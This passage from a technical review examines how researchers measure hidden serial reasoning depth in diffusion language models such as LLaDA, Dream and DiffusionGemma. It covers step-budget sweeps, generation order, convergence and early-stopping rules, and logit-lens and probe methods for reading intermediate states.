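A token with probability p carries −ln p units of information, so a confident prediction carries little. Four tokens at 0.9 carry 0.42 units in total, and nine tokens at 0.95 carry 0.46. However many tokens a step commits, the total cannot exceed f. The number of steps R therefore satisfies

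R ≥ (−ln p(x) − ε) / f

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and ε is the total error from treating tokens as independent. If ε is negligible, a text with 40 units of information needs at least 80 steps at f = 0.5 and at least 40 at f = 1. A second bound holds whatever the value of ε:

R ≥ −ln p(x) / ln((n + 1) / ((1 − f)n + 1))

For a text of n = 256 tokens with the same 40 units of information and f = 0.5, it gives at least 59 steps.

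Neither bound contains a term for reasoning depth. A story with unusual names needs more steps than a routine one, although neither story requires a chain of calculations. An answer the model is sure of carries almost no information, even if reaching it took many lookups.

Fu and colleagues checked the relationship on 200 GSM8K questions, using LLaDA and five values of f from 0.4 to 1.2. The number of steps rose linearly with the information in the response, and the slope was steeper for smaller f, which makes the sampler stricter. Accuracy stayed between 76 and 79.5 percent across all five values, so the extra steps taken by a stricter sampler did not noticeably improve it.

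This analysis left out steps in which no token met the threshold and the sampler committed the highest-confidence token anyway. At f = 0.4, such steps made up 23.5 percent of the total but supplied 66.7 percent of the information. The theorem therefore covers only a minority of the information in these responses. It also does not apply directly to a sweep with a fixed number of tokens per step, where the sampler has to commit uncertain tokens, so uncertainty leads to errors instead of extra steps.

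A one-token answer avoids most of this problem too. For longer outputs, the experimenter can calculate −ln p(x) for the chain and control responses and compare only responses with similar values.

### A schedule tied to the step number

DiffusionGemma's sampler lowers the temperature from 0.8 toward 0.4 over 48 steps. If an experimenter ends the run after 12 steps without adjusting this schedule, the temperature also never falls below about 0.7.

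Suppose the leading candidate at a position has a logit 2 higher than its only rival. The leader's probability is 94.6 percent at a temperature of 0.7 and 99.3 percent at 0.4, and the entropy falls from 0.21 to 0.04 nats. Since the sampler's entropy limit is 0.1, a shortened run will tend to accept fewer tokens. Its self-conditioning vectors also contain more of the rival candidate. Either effect could lower accuracy on a task with no chain.

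The remedy is to stretch or compress the schedule to fit the budget:

τ(t) = 0.8 − 0.4 · t / T

Here t is the step number and T is the step budget. Every run then covers the same range of temperatures, but the temperature at a given step still differs between runs of different lengths. At step 6, it is 0.75 in a run of 48 steps and 0.6 in a run of 12. The experimenter can therefore repeat the sweep at a constant temperature, such as 0.6. This may lower accuracy overall, because a constant temperature departs from the model's normal settings, but a real effect of depth should appear under both schedules.

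### Sweeps from 1 to 256 steps

Published sweeps mostly use ordinary benchmarks, where the model writes out its reasoning, so they cannot measure latent depth. They do show how strongly the decoding rule affects the curves. *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests LLaDA on a canvas of 256 positions, with budgets from 1 to 256 steps, using GSM8K, the harder math problems of MATH500, 4×4 Sudoku, and Countdown, in which the model combines three numbers to reach a target.

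The experiment used three decoding rules. Block decoding finishes each group of 64 positions before it starts the next, so it needs at least four steps. Whole-canvas decoding can fill any position at any step. The third rule is whole-canvas decoding with the model's confidence in the end-of-text token reduced during the early steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and decoding rule | 4 steps | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
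|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, blocks | 0.0 | 4.7 | 23.8 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 27.3 | 21.1 |
| Countdown, whole canvas | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Countdown, end token reduced | 9.0 | 22.3 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 38.7 | 41.8 | 39.5 |
| GSM8K, blocks | 16.8 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 48.1 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K, whole canvas | 3.9 | 12.7 | 36.9 | 42.5 | 34.3 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, end token reduced | 23.3 | 29.4 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 52.1 | 58.5 | 61.3 |
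| MATH500, blocks | 6.4 | 13.2 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 33.2 | 37.8 |
| MATH500, whole canvas | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 17.2 |
| MATH500, end token reduced | 12.2 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| Sudoku, blocks | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Sudoku, whole canvas | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Sudoku, end token reduced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

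The step budgets on the right are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's main results list several of the same scores with half as many steps. For example, they list the 61.3 percent on GSM8K at 128 steps.

Under whole-canvas decoding, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K peaks at 32 steps and then falls by almost half. LLaDA's training texts were padded with end-of-text tokens, so the model assigns those tokens high confidence before it has worked out a response. The sampler commits them early, leaving too little room for the reasoning. When the end-of-text token is down-weighted, accuracy keeps rising up to 256 steps. A fall in accuracy at large step budgets can therefore come from the sampler and be unrelated to the sequential work the task needs.

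Yang and colleagues also changed how many tokens the model commits at each step. Their ascending schedule starts with one token, when confidence is low, and doubles the number at each step, filling 256 positions in 8 steps. The next table compares it with an even 8-step schedule, with the end token reduced in both cases.

| Task | Even schedule, 8 steps | Ascending schedule, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
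| Countdown | 22.3% | 51.2% |
| GSM8K | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| MATH500 | 14.2% | 19.6% |
| Sudoku | 0.2% | 18.3% |

On Countdown and Sudoku, eight ascending steps beat every even schedule in the sweep, including those with 256 steps. The ascending runs also reduced the end token more strongly, so they differed from the even runs in more than step spacing. But the eight-step runs of both kinds made eight passes with the same weights, so failure with eight even steps does not prove that a task needs more than eight passes.

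Training can also change the curve. After reinforcement learning on Sudoku, LLaDA solved 86.0 percent of the puzzles with 64 steps and 85.4 percent with 128, so the extra steps no longer helped. When Google fine-tuned DiffusionGemma on Sudoku, the number of steps fell from 48 to 12. Fine-tuning does not change the depth of the puzzles, so the number of steps a model uses depends on its training as well as the task.

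One of LLaDA's Sudoku responses comes closer to latent reasoning than its math responses do. It lists general rules for solving a puzzle, then gives all 16 digits of a correct solution without writing out any deductions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may be implicit. But the digits can serve as intermediate results, since each one LLaDA commits narrows the options for the others and remains in the answer.

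Sensitivity to training data also appears in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Dream on GSM8K with a token budget of 1,024. When the number of steps was cut from 1,024 to 256, the original model's accuracy fell from 68.9 to 35.0 percent. A copy fine-tuned on ordinary chains of thought fell from 78.0 to 46.5 percent. Another copy, fine-tuned on examples with several independent solutions side by side, fell from 85.1 to 57.4 percent under the usual confidence-based rule, but only from 83.6 to 60.9 percent when the sampler worked on all the solutions at every step. The questions were the same throughout, so the different losses do not reflect different task depths.

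Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, interpret such losses as evidence that models need enough passes to reason. They tested LLaDA and Dream on BigGSM, a set of math problems that call for long solutions. With a canvas of 128 positions and responses of about 80 tokens, accuracy fell by more than 10 percent at 64 steps and by about 40 percent at 32. However, the models also had to fill two positions per step at 64 steps and four at 32. Factorization error could therefore explain the same drop, and the experiment has no control to separate its effect from that of having too few passes.

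### Changing the order at a fixed number of steps

Another kind of experiment keeps the number of steps constant and changes which positions the model fills first. Every run then has the same number of passes and the same number of tokens per step, so any change in accuracy must come from what earlier tokens make available to later passes.

Li and colleagues compared filling masked positions from left to right, in order of the model's confidence, and at random. They measured how often the sampler filled the leftmost masked position, so a strict left-to-right order scores 1. Under the confidence rule, LLaDA scored 0.73 and Dream 0.92, which means Dream wrote almost like an autoregressive model even though it could choose any order. Dream's accuracy was 78.2 percent both from left to right and by confidence, while LLaDA's was 71.9 percent from left to right and 51.9 percent by confidence.

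Random order brought the left-to-right score close to zero, and accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 collapsed. The effect on LLaDA may be understated, because its confidence-based and random orders had to be applied within blocks to produce valid output, which preserves some left-to-right order.

Passes evidently help little when they come in the wrong order. This fits Svete and Sabharwal's theory, in which a model gains power from extra steps only if it fills in helpful intermediate results first. But random order can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to reasoning, because it forces the model to choose a word in the middle of a sentence before the rest is filled in. A matched control without a chain, run in the same random order, would show how much of the loss comes from the chain.

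Several experiments suggest that diffusion language models return to a nearly left-to-right order when reasoning gets harder. Chen and colleagues studied d1 and Trado, two diffusion models trained for reasoning. On simple problems, over 47 percent of answers appeared within the first 30 percent of denoising steps. For the equation x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model could write the quadratic formula and the solution x = −1 within a few steps of each other, then fill in the working between them. On complex problems, answers appeared later and the models wrote their reasoning roughly in order.

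Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined a model with 100 billion parameters, LLaDA2-flash, on 58 benchmarks. They measured order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs in left-to-right order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

If a model writes four tokens in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, five pairs are in order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 on math, reasoning and coding tasks, and lower on language understanding, tool-use and agent tasks.

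With this formula, τ still depends partly on parallelism, although Zhong and colleagues present it as a way to separate order from parallelism. Pairs of tokens written in the same step are neither in order nor reversed, but they still count toward the total number of pairs. If a model writes eight tokens strictly from left to right, two per step, 4 of the 28 pairs are tied and τ is only 0.86. The order on reasoning tasks may therefore be even closer to left-to-right than it appears from the scores.

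Sudoku is an exception, as the models tended to start with the easier blanks, where the digits were more certain, instead of filling them in by position. A solver would do the same if each digit helped to determine the next.

LLaDA2-flash also wrote more tokens per step when its answer was correct than when it was wrong. The tokens it wrote together were mostly routine, such as line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases. So a correct response can take fewer steps than an incorrect one to a question of the same depth.

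In one example, a small permutation task, three soccer players swap positions three times, and the model has to name one player's final position. The model wrote down all the positions after every swap rather than trying to work out the answer silently. If models do this on most hard problems, varying the number of denoising steps on standard benchmarks mainly measures how many steps they need to write out their reasoning.

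### Weakening individual passes

An experimenter can also keep every step but weaken some of the passes, either by skipping some of the network's layers or by substituting a smaller model at chosen steps. Layer skipping was tried in diffusion language models in March 2026, and model substitution followed in April. Either change can leave the number of steps, the number of tokens per step and the temperature schedule the same, which removes the main confounds of a sweep.

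Substituting a smaller model at some steps can help locate the passes that advance a chain. In a 12-step run, the experimenter could use the smaller model for steps 1 to 3, then in separate runs for steps 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. If performance on the chain task drops most when the smaller model is used for steps 4 to 6, and performance on the control task does not, those passes probably did part of the sequential work.

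A result with no drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because later passes of the full model may redo the missing work. The reverse test helps with this. The full model runs only one group of three steps, the small model runs the rest, and the experimenter checks which group restores the most accuracy. The prompt should include the facts needed for the task, since a smaller model may fail only because it knows less.

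The two models need the same vocabulary. In DiffusionGemma, the self-conditioning vectors may also be incompatible, because a smaller model may use shorter ones. The experimenter can instead pass on the token probabilities and multiply them by the receiving model's own embedding matrix, but that model must have been trained with self-conditioning to use the result.

Skipping layers reduces the sequential work a single pass can do. Suppose a model can do two lookups per pass, so a chain of 12 lookups takes six passes. If removing some layers limits it to one lookup per pass, the same chain should take 12 passes. By varying the number of layers and steps together, the experimenter can test whether extra passes make up for missing layers. If they do on the chain but not on the control, the passes are probably supplying sequential depth.

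If extra passes do not help, the missing layers may have done something that repetition cannot replace, such as finding the right table in the prompt. Skipping layers also gives the remaining ones inputs they never received in training, which can hurt performance on any task. The experimenter should therefore first find layers whose removal barely affects the control task, and skip only those when testing the chain. In DiffusionGemma, the experimenter can skip layers in the denoising passes while keeping all of them in the pass that reads the prompt.

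## Stopping refinement early

In a sweep over step budgets, an experimenter runs each question several times and compares the final answers. The experimenter can also find the convergence step of a single run, which is the denoising step after which the model's predicted answer no longer changes. Later steps cannot have contributed to the answer.

### Reading the answer and ending the run

The experimenter reads the answer at step t by recording the most probable token at the answer position, even if that position is still masked, and then lets the run continue. Recording the token does not change the canvas, so the final output stays the same.

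Ending the run at step t can change the output, unlike reading the model's prediction at that step. To end the run, the sampler fills every remaining position at once with its most probable token. A one-token answer matches the reading at step t, but later passes can no longer correct it. The other remaining positions are filled in the same pass, which increases factorization error.

*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaDA is asked how many bolts of fiber a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. About halfway through the run, the canvas already ended with the correct answer, 3, but the positions for the calculation 2/2 = 1 were still masked. Ending the run at that point keeps the 3 and fills in the calculation in one pass, whereas only recording the 3 lets the model write the calculation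 normally.

The experimenter has to know where on the canvas an answer will appear in order to read it. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) places fixed markers on the canvas in advance to set aside one region for reasoning and another for the answer. An autoregressive model has no answer position to inspect, so the experimenter must cut off its reasoning and prompt it for an answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that the wording of that prompt can change the answer, even after identical reasoning.

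### What the convergence step limits

If an answer settles at step t, the model used at most t passes on that canvas to produce it. If the model can do two lookups per pass, an answer that settles at step 3 can depend on at most six lookups during denoising. It may depend on fewer, because the model may have used some passes to work on other text or only to make the answer more certain. The convergence step therefore gives only an upper limit on depth.

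The limit applies to one canvas at a time, because an answer on a later canvas can also draw on the finished text of earlier ones. It doesn't count the pass that reads the prompt.

The experimenter has to check that the answer stays the same, because a first match with the correct answer may be luck. A model that guesses at random among four options at each of ten steps has a 76 percent chance of hitting the correct option at least once in the first five steps.

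### Early answers in LLaDA

For their main measurement, Li and colleagues ran LLaDA on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and recorded when the most probable tokens first matched the correct answer. They counted only responses whose final text contained that answer.

The experiment compared LLaDA's usual confidence-based sampler with one that commits positions in random order. In some runs, "Answer:" was also written near the end of the canvas. Among GSM8K responses with a correct final answer, the table gives the share in which that answer had appeared by each point in refinement.

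| Sampler | "Answer:" on the canvas | By 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, blocks of 32 | No | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first, blocks of 32 | Yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, whole canvas | No | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Random order, whole canvas | Yes | 94.6% | Not stated |

On MMLU, as many as 99 percent of the answers that ended up correct had already appeared by the halfway point. Li and colleagues summarize their two highest figures by saying that up to 97 and 99 percent of instances can be decoded correctly with half the steps. But these percentages cover only the questions the model finally got right. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the random-order sampler answered only 63.8 percent of questions correctly. If 97.2 percent of those correct answers appeared by halfway, the model would have had the right answer by then on about 62 percent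 of all questions.

Random order also makes answers look early because some of their tokens are committed early by chance. Halfway through, the sampler has committed half the positions, and LLaDA cannot change them, so a one-token answer has about a 50 percent chance of being final by then. If the final response is correct, an answer token committed early must have been correct too. The observed 97.2 percent is well above 50 percent, so LLaDA also predicts many answers before committing them.

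With the usual sampler, by contrast, answers can seem to be decided late because of where they sit in the text. The sampler fills one of the canvas's 256 positions per step, block by block, so at halfway it has filled only the first 128. If the response is longer than that, the answer's position may not be fixed yet. Writing "Answer:" on the canvas fixes it, which may be why the share at 25 percent of steps rises from 7.9 to 59.7 percent on the same benchmark.

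A shorter run supports this explanation. With a budget of 128 steps, LLaDA filled two positions per step and scored 76.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 77.1 percent for the full run. Most answers therefore need no more than 128 passes, even though few had appeared by step 128 of the full run.

Li and colleagues found that wrong answers usually changed for the last time in the final 20 percent of steps. Excluding these answers makes convergence look earlier, and the questions that produced them are probably among the harder ones.

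### Stopping rules and individual tokens

Prophet, Li and colleagues' stopping rule, ends a run when the model is confident enough in its answer. At each step, it takes the difference between the highest and second-highest logit at every answer position and averages these gaps:

ḡ = (1 / |A|) Σ (highest logit − second-highest logit)

Here A is the set of answer positions. In most of the experiments, the average gap must reach 7.5 in the first third of the run, 5.0 in the second and 2.5 in the last. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 7.5 makes the leading token about 1,800 times as probable as the runner-up, while a gap of 2.5 makes it about 12 times as probable. Once the average gap reaches the threshold for that part of the run, the sampler fills all remaining positions in one pass.

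On GSM8K, with thresholds of 8.0, 5.0 and 3.5, Prophet stopped LLaDA after an average of about 160 of 256 steps, and accuracy was 77.9 percent. Dream solved 89.0 percent of Sudoku puzzles with or without Prophet, which cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.4. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, LLaDA scored 25.7 percent with Prophet and 25.2 percent without it. Both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they don't show how many steps a correct answer needs.

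In *Just on Time*, Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses. GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.1 to 68.6 percent for Dream and from 74.5 to 64.4 percent for LLaDA. They used the general thresholds instead of the stricter ones for GSM8K, which may explain part of the difference.

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, tested Prophet on news summaries with the instruction-tuned Dream. Prophet cut the number of steps by a factor of about 31, but the score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 24.4 to 2.8. They attribute the failure to Prophet monitoring only a small region of the text, where the model can become confident while the rest is still unresolved.

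Kohut and colleagues' own rule commits each token separately, once its probability is a set multiple of the runner-up's. They also derive an upper limit on how often a token committed this way would have changed later. Suppose the leader is 90 times as probable as the runner-up, so the runner-up has 1/91 of their combined probability. If the model's probabilities are accurate and one of the two tokens is correct, this share stays the same on average as more text appears. The runner-up catches up only if its share grows to 1/2, and the chance of that is at most 2/91, or 2.2 percent.

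Trained models are not perfectly calibrated, and one resulting error that Kohut and colleagues describe is especially relevant to hidden chains because the model gave an intermediate result as its answer. The problem was to find the number of gold coins in a collection of 110 that has 30 more gold coins than silver. With full decoding, Dream calculated that 40 coins were silver and then reached the correct answer, 70. With early stopping, it answered 40, because its confidence in that value was high enough to trigger the stopping rule.

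In *CAI-DLLM*, Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026) measured convergence for individual tokens. They ran LLaDA on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, with four blocks of 64 positions and 64 steps per block. They called a token stable once its top prediction had stayed the same for three consecutive steps. Tokens with a first-step confidence above 0.50 stabilized at about step 5, while those below 0.25 stabilized at about steps 30 to 50.

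A token that stays unchanged for three steps may still change later. These figures also cover all tokens, not just answer tokens, and a token may be uncertain only because its neighbors are still masked. A token that settles late is therefore not necessarily the result of a long calculation.

### Settling before commitment

A model's prediction can settle long before the sampler commits it. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (Kim and Choi, 2026) measured when each happens in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. A prediction counted as settled once it matched the model's final answer and never changed again, whether or not that answer was correct. The runs had 128 positions and 64 steps, numbered from 0.

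| Benchmark | Block length | Answer settles | Sampler commits it | Reasoning region still unwritten when the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, visual search | 128 | 6.4 | 23.7 | 89.4% |
| M³CoT, multi-step questions | 128 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 98.1% |
| ScienceQA | 128 | 1.9 | 12.1 | 96.2% |
| V\*Bench, visual search | 8 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 1.7% |

On M³CoT, LaViDa settled its answer after about two passes on average and got 71.5 percent of the questions right. Wrong answers also settled early, with 97.1 percent of the reasoning region still unwritten, compared with 98.5 percent for correct answers. Li and colleagues, by contrast, saw late changes in LLaDA's wrong answers, so early stability is not a reliable sign of correctness in every model.

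Short blocks delayed convergence on V\*Bench by about 47 steps, mainly because the sampler opened the answer's block late. Accuracy was 39.8 percent with short blocks and 41.9 percent with a single block. The model evidently did about as well without the extra passes, so the convergence step can far exceed the depth a task needs.

Once the sampler commits an answer, the model writes the remaining text around it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied this on MATH-500 in *Answer First, Reason Later*. With 512 positions, LLaDA typically committed its answer 23 percent of the way through the run and the median reasoning token at 50 percent. On canvases of 256 and 512 positions, LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 wrote 77 to 84 percent of their reasoning after the answer. With 1,024 positions, that share fell to 2 percent for LLaDA and 6 percent for LLaDA 1.5. Dream's share never exceeded 2 percent.

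*HiLo-RD* (2026) examines 155 questions that a model got wrong with a canvas of 512 positions but right with 1,024. On the smaller canvas, the model committed part of its answer near the end of the canvas before completing the reasoning. Delaying that commitment recovered correct answers without enlarging the canvas.

To test whether early commitment lowers accuracy, Yeom and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and reserved one position for the answer letter. In one condition, they prevented the model from filling that position until step 140 of 281. In the other, they delayed a single reasoning token that the model would otherwise have committed at about the same time as the answer.

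| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

The control rules out a general benefit from delaying any token. Delaying the answer lets the model use the reasoning it writes in the meantime, especially for Dream. A committed answer can therefore reflect much less computation than the model could have used.

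### The order in which DiffusionGemma accepts tokens

DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts tokens in a different way, and it can later reject them. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded its choices over 600 generations, using 20 prompts of each of six kinds and five random seeds. They measured order with a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √(n(n − s))

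C is the number of token pairs accepted in left-to-right order, D is the number accepted in reverse order, n is the number of all pairs, and s is the number accepted in the same step. τ_b only partly adjusts for pairs accepted in the same step. For eight tokens written strictly from left to right, two per step, it is 0.93, compared with 0.86 on the simpler measure of Zhong and colleagues.

The last column below removes ties completely. It is calculated from Asaria and colleagues' averages and is therefore approximate.

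| Task | τ_b | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs accepted in the same step | Other pairs in left-to-right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Code completion | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% | 80% |
| Code writing | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% | 84% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% | 83% |
| Open-ended requests | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% | 77% |
| JSON, a structured data format | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% | 46% |

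When ties are excluded, the sampler accepts tokens in a similar order across tasks other than JSON, with the left token first in about four in five pairs, so DiffusionGemma follows the order of the text only loosely. The calculation has to exclude padding at the end of the canvas, because the sampler accepts it first, which would make τ_b about −0.9.

The number of steps limits the depth of each response more directly. DiffusionGemma took 3.3 steps on average for short factual answers and 17.1 for open-ended requests. Asaria and colleagues note that the number of steps rises with the length of the text. Open-ended requests probably take more steps because their answers are longer, not because they need deeper reasoning.

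The step at which the sampler accepts a token is a poor substitute for the convergence step. Self-conditioning can carry a settled prediction through several steps before the sampler accepts it. The sampler can also accept a token too early, and in 380 of the 600 generations it later rejected at least one token it had accepted. Recording the leading prediction at every step avoids both problems.

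Confidence is also a more reliable sign that stopping is safe on some tasks than on others. On GSM8K, all responses in the most confident third were correct, compared with 61.8 percent in the least confident third. On factual questions, confidence did not predict correctness.

### Dependence on the written reasoning

If an answer settles late, the experimenter still needs to know whether it depended on written reasoning or on a hidden calculation. The August 2026 experiments in which DiffusionGemma settled later on harder problems also addressed this question.

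For each trick question, counting problem, hard calculation and multi-step problem, the researchers took the median convergence step over five seeds. To test how much each answer depended on the reasoning around it, they held the model's own reasoning fixed on the canvas, replaced a fraction of its tokens with random ones at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. They averaged this flip rate over several fractions and compared it with the rate in runs where the reasoning was fixed but intact.

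Answers that settled later flipped more often, as did answers to harder problems. The researchers also tracked entropy in one run per problem. Answers that depended little on the reasoning became certain before the reasoning did, while those that depended strongly on it became certain only afterward.

On easy problems, DiffusionGemma may generate an explanation for an answer it has already reached. Readers cannot tell this from the text. On harder problems, the written reasoning seems to help produce the answer, so those passes do not count toward effective latent serial depth.

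Combining the two measurements helps to locate possible hidden chains:

| | Answer rarely flips | Answer often flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles early** | A short calculation, recall or a guess | Reasoning that the model wrote early |
| **Settles late** | Possibly a long hidden chain | An answer that waited for written reasoning |

Given the correlation, answers that settle late but rarely flip are probably uncommon, though some may exist. They could also settle late for other reasons, such as the model's uncertainty about where to place them. A high flip rate is also imperfect evidence of dependence, because random tokens can mislead a model even when it does not need the text they replace. DiffusionGemma is trained on random tokens, so they probably disrupt it less than they disrupt LLaDA.

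### Explanations for early convergence

Many answers may settle early because the questions are easy. Kohut and colleagues sorted 500 GSM8K responses by how much their stopping rule had shortened the run. The error rate was 30 percent in the fifth shortened least and 7 percent in the fifth shortened most. Kim and Choi found that DiffusionGemma did not need written reasoning on V\*Bench. Among responses with a usable answer, it was right 64.0 percent of the time when asked to reason and 64.4 percent when asked for only a letter.

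Shortcuts, such as rejecting implausible options or recalling a memorized answer, are another likely cause. Yeom and colleagues' delay experiment fits this explanation, because an early answer based on a shortcut should improve when the model has time to write its reasoning.

Autoregressive models also reach many answers early, so early answers do not require repeated denoising. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models generated 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. The result depends on the task, though. When the model in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) had to answer after its first reasoning step, it was correct in fewer than 5 percent of the cases that it eventually solved.

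The model may also compute the answer internally before it writes the reasoning. This would be hidden computation, but it would have to be short because the answer converges early. LaViDa had made about two passes when its M³CoT answers settled, and the sampler had committed only a few of the 128 tokens. Only those tokens pass from one step to the next, so nearly all the computation must have fit into a single pass. In DiffusionGemma, the vectors could carry more of the computation between steps.

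Tasks with known serial depth and one-token answers can help separate these explanations. If the convergence step rises with serial depth, but does not rise on a matched control, the model is probably using the extra passes to work through the task's serial steps.

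## Reading and restricting the intermediate states

The convergence step shows when an answer stops changing, but not what the earlier passes computed. An experimenter can investigate this by looking for intermediate results in the model's states, then removing some of the information that passes between steps and checking whether the answer changes. In a chain of six table lookups, reading the states might reveal the second and fourth digits. Removing those digits would show whether the model needs them to compute the sixth.

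### The logit lens and linear probes

The last operation in a language model multiplies an internal state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a logit for every vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a state from an earlier layer:

logits = W_U · h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the state at one position after layer ℓ, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks tokens by the scores they would get if the model stopped at that layer. A diffusion model has one such ranking for every layer, position and denoising step.

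According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main weakness of the lens is that it assumes the earlier state is already in the format the output layer expects. If a middle layer stores a digit in another format, the lens can miss it.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the lens to CODI, an autoregressive model that reasons in vectors instead of words before it answers. The task is to apply a polynomial rule several times, so the experimenters know every intermediate value and can plot the probability that the lens gives it at each position. If each value becomes readable later than the one before, the model is probably building the chain gradually. If the final value is readable from the beginning, the model's answer was fixed early. The same plot would work for a diffusion model, with denoising steps in place of positions.

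A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. It scores each possible value as w · h + b, where h is the state and the weights w and constant b are learned. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses linear probes to decode the nesting depth of a bracket sequence, from 0 to 10, and tests them on the fifth of the data left out of training. A probe doesn't depend on the output format, so it can find values that the logit lens misses, but it needs labeled examples of each value.

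On a lookup chain, the experimenter would train a separate probe for each intermediate digit at each denoising step. If the model does two lookups per pass, the probes should first recover the second digit after step 1, the fourth after step 2, and the sixth after step 3. If they recover every intermediate digit after step 1, a single pass probably completed the whole chain.

Not all of these tools carry over easily to DiffusionGemma. Engels and colleagues had trouble getting the logit lens to work on the layers inside a pass, and they don't know why. A Jacobian lens worked better in follow-up experiments in August 2026. It first multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. A lens fitted to Gemma 4 mostly worked on DiffusionGemma too, as did linear probes trained on Gemma 4 to recognize 56 concepts, such as clickbait.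 On some problems, the lens showed a number at an earlier position than the one where it appears in the text, so an experimenter who looks only at the answer position could miss part of a chain.

Reading the self-conditioning vectors between passes is simpler because the sampler makes each vector from a list of token probabilities, which the experimenter can save and read directly.

### What the leading tokens are

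To find out what these lists contain, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used all 48 steps on every canvas and let responses run to 1,024 tokens, or four canvases. At each position and step they extracted the likely tokens, using either the eight most probable or all those with a probability above 0.03. They then put each token in the first category that fitted:

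- **Final:** the token that ends up at that position.
- **Adjacent:** a token that ends up within ten positions of it.
- **Similar to final:** one of the 50 nearest neighbors of the final token in Gemma 4 31B's embedding matrix.
- **Similar to adjacent:** a near neighbor of a token that ends up close by.
- **Other:** anything else, which they counted as uninterpretable.

With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85 percent of the tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. The lists of eight contained many more uninterpretable tokens, especially at late steps. At those steps the model usually gives one token nearly all the probability, so the other seven are mostly noise, although the researchers could not rule out that they carry information. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* adds that the uncategorized early tokens may also be interpretable, for example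 as guesses at a different wording.

Although the categories are broad, random tokens would rarely fit them. Twenty-one positions with about 51 tokens each cover at most 1,071 entries, or 0.4 percent of the vocabulary. Common words and punctuation marks are more likely to match by accident, because many stretches of 21 tokens contain a comma or a "the".

A more serious limitation for measuring depth is that the study may not distinguish intermediate results from rough guesses at the answer. Suppose the answer position holds a 7 at one step, a 2 at the next, and finally a 5. Digits are probably close neighbors in the embedding matrix, so the study would count the 7 and the 2 as "similar to final", though they could equally be successive results in a chain of lookups. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether the model uses the likely tokens as a chain, despite good evidence that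 people can read most of them. Ordinary chat prompts also seldom require a long chain of intermediate results that don't appear in the response.

### Intermediate values in two case studies

Reading the intermediate states can reveal much of the process behind an answer, as it did when DiffusionGemma corrected its count of square numbers from 9 to 8. At step 3, the predictions were split about equally between two versions of the sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer. The leading two-digit answer was 12. At step 4, the model settled on a single digit, which moved all the later words one position earlier, and 9 became the leading answer.

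These readings do not show why the model later changed the 9 to an 8. There are eight squares strictly between 400 and 800, from 21² to 28², and including 400 (20²) makes nine. The model may have made an arithmetic mistake at step 4, or it may have first interpreted "between" as including 400 and later as excluding it. The leading tokens would look the same in both cases.

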